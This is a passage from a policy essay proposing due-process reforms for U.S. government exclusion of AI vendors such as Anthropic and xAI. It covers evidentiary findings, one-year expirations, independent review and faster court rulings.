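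No list can anticipate every kind of misconduct, so officials would still need something like the catch-all clause, but they could be required to give fuller reasons when they use it. For supply chain risks, Congress could state whether openly announced limits on a product's use count as manipulation. If it says they do, companies will know that insisting on such limits could get them excluded.

#### Findings before exclusion

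Before excluding a company, an official should have to establish the facts and let the company see and answer the unclassified evidence. The D.C. Circuit took this approach in August 2026 in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the department had labeled a Chinese military company. The court found that the department should have given Hesai notice first. It sent the decision back to the department but left the label in place in the meantime.

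Some threats may require immediate action. Officials could keep the power to act immediately for a short period, perhaps 60 days, if a senior official explains in writing what harm might happen in that time. Such an explanation would have been hard to write in Anthropic's case, since the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

For misconduct, the rule could count final rulings, admissions and facts that the agency has proved itself, but not open investigations or contested citations. This would avoid the main fault of the 2014 order. Officials could then not exclude xAI over Grok's images until a ruling, an admission or their own evidence had established what the company knew. Supporters of a bar would probably find that frustrating, but officials could still pause the use of a faulty product while they investigated.

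#### Time limits

Debarment already has an end date, and a designation could likewise expire after one year unless the agency made a new finding based on current evidence. Models change so quickly that last year's finding may concern a product nobody uses anymore. An expiration date would also give a company that accepts the government's terms, or an agency that finds a technical solution, a set time to revisit the decision. The 2018 act's annual review partly serves this purpose, but the exclusion stays in place if the agency does nothing.

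#### Independent review

The person who assesses a company's risk should not also negotiate with it. The department's rule assigning the assessment to its intelligence office would have kept these roles separate, but the department didn't follow it. An inspector general or an official at another agency could also check the assessment, including any classified evidence that the company can't see.

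Courts are the strongest outside check, but their review can come too late to matter. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition, by which time the department had moved most of its classified AI work to other models. Even if Anthropic had won, the department would have had little reason to move that work back. Congress could require courts to rule within, for example, 60 days when the company is American and the exclusion is already in force. Until the ruling, the department could stop new purchases but would have to leave working systems alone unless it showed an immediate danger.

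Judges will probably keep deferring to the military on questions of risk. Deferring is safer when the record shows what officials knew and when they decided. Lin could see that Michael's memo came after Hegseth's order because the dates were in the file. Officials acting in bad faith could learn to prepare better paperwork, but they would have to involve more people, some of whom might refuse.
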